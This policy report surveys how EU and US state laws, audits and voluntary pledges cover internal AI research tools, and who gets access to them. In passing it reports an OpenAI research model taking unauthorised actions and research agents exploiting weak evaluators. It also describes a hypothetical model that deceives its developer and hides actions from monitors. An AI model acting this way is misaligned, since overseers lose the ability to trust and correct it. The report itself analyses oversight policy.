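METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access. Another company could refuse unless a law gave someone a right to the information. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on developers of the most capable AI models, and several companies have made promises of their own. Most of these rules take full effect when a company releases a model. They are harder to apply to a research tool that a company uses only internally, such as an agent that looks for faster ways to train the next model.

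### Two research exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) does not apply to some research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", although the Act covers tests in real-world conditions.

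The word "sole" limits the first exclusion. Software that only runs the A-Lab's experiments would probably be exempt, but AlphaEvolve would not, because Google sells it to logistics companies and other customers. An agent that runs on Claude inside Anthropic may be doing research, but Claude is also a commercial product. A model built only for AI research would have a stronger claim to the exemption, even if its discoveries went into a product with millions of users. A regulator could still argue that improving a commercial product does not count as scientific research under the Act.

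The Act's preamble also discusses general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It says a developer's duties should not apply to its own model if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. An agent that writes most of the code for a commercial model is arguably essential to that product. But a preamble only guides interpretation, so a company could still argue that it has no duties for a model it has never put on the market.

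Duties are much clearer once a company offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It must keep technical documentation that covers the training methods and main design choices, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the EU's AI Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, secure it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

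The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What three states require

The state laws deal with internal use more directly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large frontier developer is one that has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The three laws therefore do not cover the A-Lab or FutureHouse unless they begin training frontier models.

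The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A flawed drug candidate or a false proof wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk.

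| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
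| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits and safety frameworks from 2028 |

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased models and how the developer reviews a model before deciding to use it "extensively internally". When the developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments.

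The company must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk for its internal models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

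SB 53 therefore applies to an internal research agent if the agent runs on a frontier model. But the law doesn't specify what a risk assessment must examine. It relies on the company's own framework, which the company must follow or face a penalty, so a company that writes a vague framework has fewer commitments it can violate. The law also doesn't require a developer to tell the state how much research AI has taken over, for example by reporting a figure like Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

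New York's duties are similar. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and lets the new office consider further reporting requirements. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The law would cover a research agent built in San Francisco if the company also ran it in its New York office, but not if staff used it only in San Francisco. The Act exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

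### When an internal problem becomes an incident

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

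OpenAI suspended its long-running research model after the model took unauthorised actions, and the case shows how narrow that category is. If the model hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the model had used deception and its behaviour showed such an increase in risk. An agent that openly ignored an instruction would not qualify, and neither would one that accidentally introduced a serious fault into the next model's training.

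If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public learns much less. From 2027, California will publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents.

Employees may know about a problem long before a regulator does. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's frontier AI law. An engineer who adopts a new training method may not have that responsibility, although each state's general whistleblower law can protect other employees who report violations. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before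 passing the bill.

Large developers in both states must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly and inform directors at least quarterly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this process as an Illinois addition, but California's SB 53 contains nearly the same wording.

### What an Illinois auditor will examine

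Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Its bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material departure from the law's requirements and describe the evidence reviewed. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

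The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework promises to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company ran the test, but doesn't have to judge the quality of the test or repeat it. The framework must cover internal use, so the auditor can ask for records about a research agent that was never released to customers. That makes Illinois' law the strongest of the three on this point, though a company with a weak framework could still pass.

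A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and requires developers only to explain how they use third parties.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI models. A California Senate press release calls the framework voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire such an organisation.

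A developer might still want an audit, because SB 813 makes it relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, although it doesn't decide the case. A company that had passed a good audit could use it to show that it had taken care.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The agency must open registration by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits covered by the law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency may remove auditors who violate the rules. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

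Neither law would bring anyone into a company to examine an internal research tool. The two laws could make a later audit requirement easier to introduce, because the state would already have standards and a list of auditors. The timing is awkward for Illinois because its first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to open.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

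In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on the inside. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). As written, these pledges cover internal tools better than any of the laws do, because evaluators who work alongside staff could see a research agent in use, ask why the company adopted its ideas and notice problems that quarterly summaries leave out.

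Most of the evidence on how such access works in practice comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which showed that outsiders with access can reach a different conclusion from the developer. The investigation began a month before Amodei's pledge, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has kept that pledge.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).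 An appointment doesn't by itself give an official the power to inspect or fine a private company.

A board committee may be able to stop a project, which an auditor can't do, but the committee's members are directors of the company they oversee. The auditor's value will depend on who chooses it, whether it can see internal models and whether it can publish its findings.

State law could make these promises enforceable. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its use of outside assessors, and the state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its framework. If Anthropic wrote embedded evaluators into its framework, turning them away could cost it up to $1 million per violation. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

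### Following one discovery through the rules

Suppose that in 2029 an agent inside a large Californian company finds a training method that halves the computing needed. Engineers use it for the company's next model, which turns out to have a dangerous capability. The company operates in all three states and plans to sell the model in the EU. Training still takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above every threshold.

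| Date | Event | Who outside the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The agent finds the method | Nobody |
| 1 March | The company starts training the new model | The European Commission, within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will pass the EU threshold |
| 1 June | Tests show that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon | The three state agencies, in the next quarterly summary, if the company has assessed the risk from internal use |
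| 1 October | The company releases the model | The public, through a transparency report no later than that day |
| Early 2030 | An auditor completes the Illinois audit for 2029 | The public and Illinois officials, through a redacted report within 30 days |

The company's notice to the Commission in March would report the size of the training run but not the capability, which the company wouldn't yet know about. A state agency might not hear about the danger until 1 September, seven months after the agent found the method and three months after the tests. It might not hear even then, because the company could treat help with weapons as a risk of public release, conclude that its own staff are unlikely to misuse the model, and leave that risk out of the internal-use assessment.

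The shorter deadlines for incidents wouldn't apply, because a dangerous capability is not an incident. But if the model hid its actions from the company's monitors on 10 July, and the company recognised at once that this had greatly increased the risk of catastrophe, it would have until 13 July to tell New York and Illinois, and until 25 July to tell California.

None of these documents has to connect the capability to the method, or record that an agent found the method. The EU's technical documentation would describe the training process, but the Commission would need to ask for it. If the method had caused the problem, for example by weakening the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, other teams in the company might keep using the method. A provenance record linking the method to the agent, the tests and the person who approved it would let an auditor find the affected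 models. A company could include such a record in its framework, but none of the laws specifically requires one.

### The expense of checking

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Companies would also have to pay for the audits and for staff to prepare them.

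Large developers can afford to pay for outside checks. Illinois and New York already divide the cost of administering their laws among the developers they cover. If a scheme of outside checks cost $10 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

Duplication is a better argument than cost alone, since a developer may have to report one incident to three states under two different deadlines. All three laws let a developer meet at least the incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules that the state has approved. But federal legislation was still stalled in September 2026, and MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027.

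### Trade secrets and redacted reports

A training method that halves the cost of a model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, so developers have good reason to worry about leaks from auditors and regulators. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises. Developers may also redact trade secrets from published reports if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

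These rules protect secrets well, but they may keep evidence from the officials who enforce the law. Illinois' attorney general is entitled to the audit report only "with redactions". If officials hold an unredacted copy, the Act exempts it from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. It would be safer to let a few officials read the full report at the company's offices, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

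### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois and SB 813 both allow a company to pay its own auditor but forbid payments that depend on the result. Illinois also forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor may still hope to be rehired. If an annual audit paid $2 million, an auditor that expected to keep a client for five years would have $10 million at stake when deciding how severely to describe a fault.

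Companies have long paid for their own financial audits, and most of those audits are useful. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company for auditing and consulting. AI auditing also has fewer experienced firms and less settled standards than financial auditing. California's registry should help a little by making it possible to remove bad auditors.

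DLA Piper (2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. Developers would still hire them, however. A stronger rule would have a public agency choose the auditor and pay it from fees collected from all developers, much as Illinois already collects its administrative costs. METR avoids the conflict of interest by refusing payment, although it depends on companies for access. A nonprofit might also struggle to audit every large developer each year.

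### Developers and models below the thresholds

A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and sold only $100 million of services wouldn't be a large developer, because investment isn't revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about a released model, but it wouldn't need a framework, quarterly summaries or an Illinois audit. The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, so the start-up might not be penalized even for failing to report an incident.

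California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but they acknowledged in SB 53 that such companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. The revenue test also has the advantage that a company can easily tell whether it qualifies.

The computing threshold has a problem that automated research could make worse. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous capability used to take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If an agent's discovery halves the requirement, the same capability takes

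1.5 × 10²⁶ / 2 = 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is below the state threshold. The new model is just as dangerous as the old one, but it is no longer a frontier model, so even a large developer would owe the states no transparency report or internal-use summary for it. The EU's threshold would still cover it, and the Commission can also designate less computing-intensive models as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as their capabilities.

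SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass, and an agent could find another improvement in the meantime. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer than one based on computing. But a company knows how much computing it plans to use before training begins, whereas it usually can't tell what a model can do until it has trained and tested it.

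## Who may use the strongest research tools

None of these laws gives an outside researcher the right to use a company's research tool. The company decides when to release it, to whom and at what price, and may block uses it considers dangerous. Google used AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving better programs, for about two years before putting it on general sale. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models widely but reserve some capabilities for users they have vetted.

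### From Google's staff to Google's customers

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year when Google announced the system on 14 May 2025, so the company must have had a working version by May 2024.

| Date | Who could use AlphaEvolve | Google's head start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google and its collaborators, with a programme planned for selected academics | At least 12 months |
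| December 2025 | Cloud customers admitted to a private preview | At least 18 months |
| July 2026 | Any Google Cloud customer with the right licence | At least 25 months |

In May 2025, academics could only fill in a form to register their interest in the system. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said that it used too much computing power to offer free of charge, but that the company was committed to giving access to as many scientists as possible (Gibney, 2025, *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*). Some scientists got access by working with Google, including the mathematician Terence Tao (Google DeepMind, 2026).

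Businesses had to apply through a Google Cloud representative to join the private preview of AlphaEvolve (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). General availability removed that step. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced on 9 July that all customers of Google's enterprise AI platform could use the system.

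### What it costs and where it runs

Each AlphaEvolve user needs a licence for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organisations. Any tier is enough, even a trial, according to Google Cloud's *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*. *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a starting price of $30 per user per month for the Standard and Plus editions, so a research group of five would pay at least $1,800 a year for either edition.

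Users also pay for every candidate program that AlphaEvolve generates. A tutorial from Google mentions this charge without giving a rate, and the launch announcement didn't disclose a price either, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) pointed out. The company's general prices for Gemini models allow a rough guess. Text is billed in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Argon, AlphaEvolve's current default model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written until the end of November 2026. Suppose that AlphaEvolve charges these rates and that each candidate requires the model to read 20,000 tokens and write 5,000. A search through 6,000 candidates, about as many as the payments company Klarna explored in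 three weeks, would cost

6,000 × (0.02 × $2 + 0.005 × $10) = $540.

The price doubles in December, which would make it $1,080. Scoring the candidates could easily cost more. If each one needed an hour on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, the evaluations would add $12,000.

The July announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), mentions no academic price. It describes two research institutions among the early users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory got access through a partnership between Google DeepMind and the US Department of Energy. A laboratory at Old Dominion University in Virginia ran its searches on a cluster in Google's cloud.

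Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the United States, the European Union and "global" as service locations. These describe where the service runs, not which countries' residents may buy it. The early users included Kuro Games, a Chinese studio, so Google hasn't confined AlphaEvolve to America and Europe. Google Cloud says customers that must meet the security standards of the US federal government or the Defense Department have no access by default and have to ask their account team for it.

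### What a licence lets outsiders check

Paying customers can now test AlphaEvolve on their own problems, an improvement on 2025, when outsiders had only Google's results. The performance figures published at the launch came from Google or from customers quoted on its blog, and InfoQ found no independent benchmarks among them. Customers still can't test the scheduling rule in Google's data centres.

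Repeating someone else's search is harder, because Google keeps changing the default model. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash before 30 June 2026, 3.5 Flash in July, 3.8 Flash in early October and 4 Argon from 26 October. Google Cloud no longer supports 2.5 Flash for new experiments, so a scientist who wants to repeat a search from the private preview can't use the model that most likely produced it. The stored settings of those early experiments don't name the model if the user accepted the default.

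Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, foresaw this kind of problem. He told Gibney in 2025 that he would wait for an open version, because DeepMind could withdraw or change its own version.

Customers may also be unable to establish whether a result was in a model's training data. Hong Qin, who leads the Old Dominion project, says AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The laboratory may not have supplied the formula, but AlphaEvolve's underlying model, Gemini, could have learned it in training. Only Google can examine the training data, so neither the laboratory nor its critics can rule that out.

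AlphaEvolve's customers keep their test data private, since the evaluator runs on their own machines and sends back only scores and comments. But AlphaEvolve logs the full source code of every candidate program, so a company worried about its trade secrets would have to consider what those programs reveal.

### The open copies

The AlphaEvolve white paper described the method well enough for others to build similar systems, and at least three are free to download: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. The first two appeared in 2025, before Google opened its private preview of AlphaEvolve. All three can work with models from several companies or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

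Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CODEEVOLVE* that their system, CodeEvolve, matches or surpasses AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems. The problems include packing circles into a square and placing points to minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them. The research unit of Inter&Co, a Brazilian bank, developed CodeEvolve with two universities.

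| Problem | Result of the comparison | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Circles in a square, 26 and 32 circles | CodeEvolve better on both | Up to 0.06% |
| Circles in a rectangle | Equal | None |
| Spacing of points, two versions | CodeEvolve better on both | Less than 0.002% |
| Hexagons in a hexagon, 11 and 12 hexagons | AlphaEvolve better on both | 0.2% and 1.5% |
| Two autocorrelation inequalities | AlphaEvolve better on both | 0.7% and 8.3% |

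CodeEvolve won four problems by very small margins, tied one and lost four, one of them by a wide margin. A small improvement can still be a real mathematical advance when a result is close to the best possible. But counting the wins and the tie as five out of nine gives a 0.002% win the same weight as an 8.3% loss.

The comparison uses the same problems and scoring for both systems, and anyone can measure a finished packing of circles, so there is little doubt about the scores. But the comparison doesn't control for how the systems reached them. Assumpção and colleagues couldn't run AlphaEvolve, so they used Google's published numbers, and they acknowledge that the two systems may have had different computing budgets. The systems also used different language models. CodeEvolve may have had more or fewer attempts at each problem than AlphaEvolve, and its developers knew the score they had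 to beat.

The choice of model matters for access. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems with Gemini 2.5, one of Google's closed models, and on three with the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B in the main comparison. So the fully open combination, which nobody can withdraw, did less well than the headline result suggests. But it passed AlphaEvolve's score on the 26-circle problem after about $6 of model use, while the Gemini version cost about $35.

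Assumpção and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all used Qwen3-Coder-30B with matching settings and budgets. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems. Each system had only three runs per problem, and settings that suit CodeEvolve may not suit the other two, but this test is better evidence about the quality of the search method than the comparison with AlphaEvolve.

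These tests show that a university group can have a useful system of this kind without Google's permission, but none of them shows that an open copy could match the AlphaEvolve that Google sells today, which uses newer models.

### One researcher and $180

Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, built an agent that he describes as suitable for one person with a laptop and a cloud account. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), he reports applying it to 14 problems in six days of October 2026, for about $180 in model use. The agents that proposed solutions ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells commercially. Each worked for up to an hour, writing and running its own search programs, and most problems needed no more than about 15 such attempts.

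The paper claims four results beyond the published state of the art, all in quantum information. One is a circuit that prepares a particular state in a 23-qubit error-correcting code. It uses 44 two-qubit operations in six steps, while the best earlier circuits needed 44 operations in eight steps or 45 in seven. Another result expresses a seven-qubit state as a sum of 10 simple states instead of 12, which could make some quantum computations easier to simulate on ordinary computers. The recorded model use for all four cost about $43, but one session crashed before its spending could be recorded.

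The evidence that the results are correct is stronger than a single author's word. Every solution went through automated tests that the agents proposing it couldn't alter. For one of the four results, Ganesan ran the previous record-holders' own certification program, unchanged. He has deposited data and code for the quantum results, so specialists can repeat the calculations. It is less certain that the results are new, because that depends largely on his own reading of the literature. He accepts that specialists may already have known one of them but not bothered to publish it.

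The $180 also leaves out at least $25 of graphics-processor time for one project and most of the human work. Ganesan chose and researched the problems, wrote the evaluators, fixed faults and told each new session what earlier ones had tried, with help from a coding assistant. He says his changes to the system were decisive for several results. Agents exploited weak evaluators four times, usually on their first attempt.

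He later let the system run three times without help, from choosing a problem to writing the report. The runs cost between $7.59 and $9.97 each, and all three only equalled existing records. In the first, an auditing agent found that the record the system was trying to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim. In the second, an agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so a better solution would have scored worse. None of the automatic checks caught the mistake, and if the search had found a record-breaking answer, the system would not have reported it.

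Ganesan had no employer or university behind the project, and he could buy the tools he needed. His successes were in areas where a computer can check an answer exactly. In astronomy, where exact checks weren't possible, the system found one unconfirmed planet candidate for about $58. He still depended on Anthropic continuing to sell him its model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers have a different reason to withhold a tool that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Their usual compromise is trusted access, in which they release the model or capability only to users they have vetted.

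Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved users. Safeguards typically include training a model to refuse some requests and running classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A company can switch off a classifier for one customer without training a new model. In its June 2026 system card for the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could considerably help attackers who already had substantial resources, but that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

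OpenAI applies the limit only to advanced cybersecurity requests, which the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to admit more users, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. Google has "Cyber Permissive" versions of two Gemini 4 models. According to Google Cloud, they cost the same as the ordinary versions will from December, so permission is a bigger obstacle than price.

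Biologists have had a similar scheme since August 2025, when OpenAI announced special access for life-science research in its GPT-5 system card. Applicants had to be enterprise customers with a legitimate research purpose and adequate biosafety and security controls. Those accepted could get detailed answers to dual-use questions (those whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons), but the model would still refuse to help make a weapon. OpenAI decided who qualified and could remove anyone who misused the access.

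These rules favour people backed by an institution. A virologist at a large drug company can point to a biosafety committee and a security department, but someone in Ganesan's position could not, however sound their research. A foreign university may also find it harder than a well-known American one to prove its credentials to an American company.

A refused applicant can ask the company to reconsider. A private company can generally choose its customers, so nobody outside it has to hear an appeal unless a contract or a law, such as one against discrimination, applies. A scientist whose grant application is rejected can apply to other funders, but a biologist who needs a particular model can apply only to the company that controls access to it.

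### How often filters stop legitimate work

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions in a month, 100 of them from people trying to cause harm. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the others would stop 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the blocked questions would be legitimate.

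Vetting can remove much of this problem. If approved scientists ask 80% of the legitimate questions and the company exempts these scientists from the filter, the number of legitimate questions blocked falls from about 10,000 to about 2,000. The filter still stops 95 harmful questions, provided nobody asking them has an approved account. The 2,000 legitimate questions still blocked would come mostly from students, independent researchers and others who hadn't applied or couldn't qualify.

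These numbers are invented. It would be useful for companies to report how many applications they refuse, how long a decision takes and how often a filter stops someone who later proves to have a legitimate purpose. The clearest current example of blocked research is in AI itself. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 kept it out of Kirgis and colleagues' test of research agents, which was an independent check on claims about automated research. Anthropic was one of the companies making such claims.

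### Safety and the developer's own interests

The case for restriction is strongest when one successful misuse could cause far more harm than many refusals. Delaying a vaccine project is harmful, but the project can usually continue with other tools, while an engineered epidemic can't be undone. Restriction can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attacker, because it may stop people with dangerous aims who lack the skill or money to pursue them another way. Meanwhile, vetted defenders can use the same capabilities to find and repair weaknesses.

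Opponents object to the developer making the decision, because approving one laboratory and refusing another affects which of them publishes first. The developer may have commercial reasons to favour a large customer or a partner, and if it does its own research, as Anthropic does in biology, an applicant may be a competitor. Outsiders could not tell whether a refusal on safety grounds was really made for that reason.

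Restricting access can also protect a developer's claims from independent testing. If a company announces that its model has made a discovery and only approved users can run the model, the company in effect chooses who may try to reproduce the result. Readers can check OpenAI's mathematical proofs without the model that wrote them, but they would need access to a restricted model to check a claim about how reliably it designs experiments.

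The strength of the two arguments depends on the subject. Helping a biologist make a virus more infectious is obviously dangerous, so there is good reason to ask who is making the request. Limits on AI research are harder to assess. Anthropic may fear that Claude will speed up a dangerous race, but limiting the model also hinders rival developers and outside critics, while Anthropic's own staff can use it for AI research every day.

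Developers could address much of the second argument without opening dangerous capabilities to everyone. They could publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an outside panel hear appeals. They could also offer separate access for replication, letting an evaluator run agreed tests on the company's premises. METR's investigation at Anthropic is a precedent for giving outsiders confidential access.

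### What a four-month lag changes

Restricting access to a closed model matters less once people can download an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. The figure is for general capability, so the lag in a specialised field such as virology could be longer or shorter.

Restricting a closed model mostly delays misuse. If a closed model learned to find a new kind of software flaw in January, an open-weight model might do so in May, and its users could remove any built-in safeguards. Four months may be enough for vetted security teams to repair a web browser that updates itself, but it isn't enough for hospitals to replace old equipment or for anyone to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine. Restrictions on closed models would protect people for longer if developers of open-weight models also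 held back their models' most dangerous capabilities, but companies in several countries would have to cooperate.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a scientist who is refused access may be able to do the same work a few months later. This also weakens the complaint about the developer's power. The delay is tolerable in a five-year project, but it can decide who publishes a result first. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a week after it began work on the problem. A scientist who depends on open-weight models also stays behind, because the closed models keep improving. Many university groups lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models.

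Open-weight models have an advantage for replication regardless of the lag. Anyone who keeps a copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B can rerun CodeEvolve's experiments on the same model in ten years, whereas AlphaEvolve's users have already lost access to a model that used to be the default. But results from an open-weight model don't confirm or refute what a company said about a different, closed one.

Epoch AI's estimate probably also understates how far outsiders are behind developers, who use new models before releasing them. If a company uses a model internally for three months before its release and an open-weight model catches up four months after that, outsiders who rely on the open-weight model are seven months behind the company's staff. Google's lead with AlphaEvolve was much longer. Google had the system for at least a year before announcing it, but other researchers released a similar system,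 ShinkaEvolve, about four months after the announcement, so most of Google's head start came from secrecy.

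## Public computing for researchers outside the large companies

Researchers with permission to use a company's model still have to pay to run it. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in model use for each research question they gave an agent, and Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on Astra's attempts at Bloom's conjectures. A biologist with a system like Robin also has to pay for cells, drugs, instruments and technicians.

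A large company can absorb such costs, but university researchers depend on grants and on free government computing time. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have public schemes that provide this time, and California plans one.

### How large the gap is

By Epoch AI's count in 2025, companies owned about 80% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China.

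The main American scheme for academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 3,500 graphics processors on the pilot's federally supported systems. Only 1,360 of these are Nvidia H100s or the closely related Grace Hopper chips, and the rest are older or less powerful. Other federal programmes allocate time on some of the same machines.

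CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, earlier estimated that the pilot's capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. It counted 29,000 graphics processors, most of them probably in Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that has since been retired.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts industry's recent investment in new AI data centres at more than $100 billion. If half of $100 billion went on processors at $30,000 each, that would buy about 1.7 million, more than a thousand times NAIRR's 1,360. The gap in research computing is smaller, because many of the companies' processors serve paying customers. But a company can move processors from customers to research when it has a promising idea.

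### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is open to researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the United States, for work that involves AI. Most of its resources don't require American citizenship. Users must make their results openly available and finish using the resources within 12 months.

According to Dahan and colleagues, applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it. A committee then matches successful projects to machines or services, and may grant less than requested or offer a different system. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. Those who only want to test a single system can get a decision within two weeks.

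After a three-month wait, a researcher could start a project with a different model from the one they had planned around. Google, for example, changed AlphaEvolve's default model three times in about four months.

Requests to the pilot have had fairly good odds of approval. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists 350 approved projects from more than 600 requests by April 2025, a rate of at most 58%, though some of the other requests may still have been under review. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators served by September 2026.

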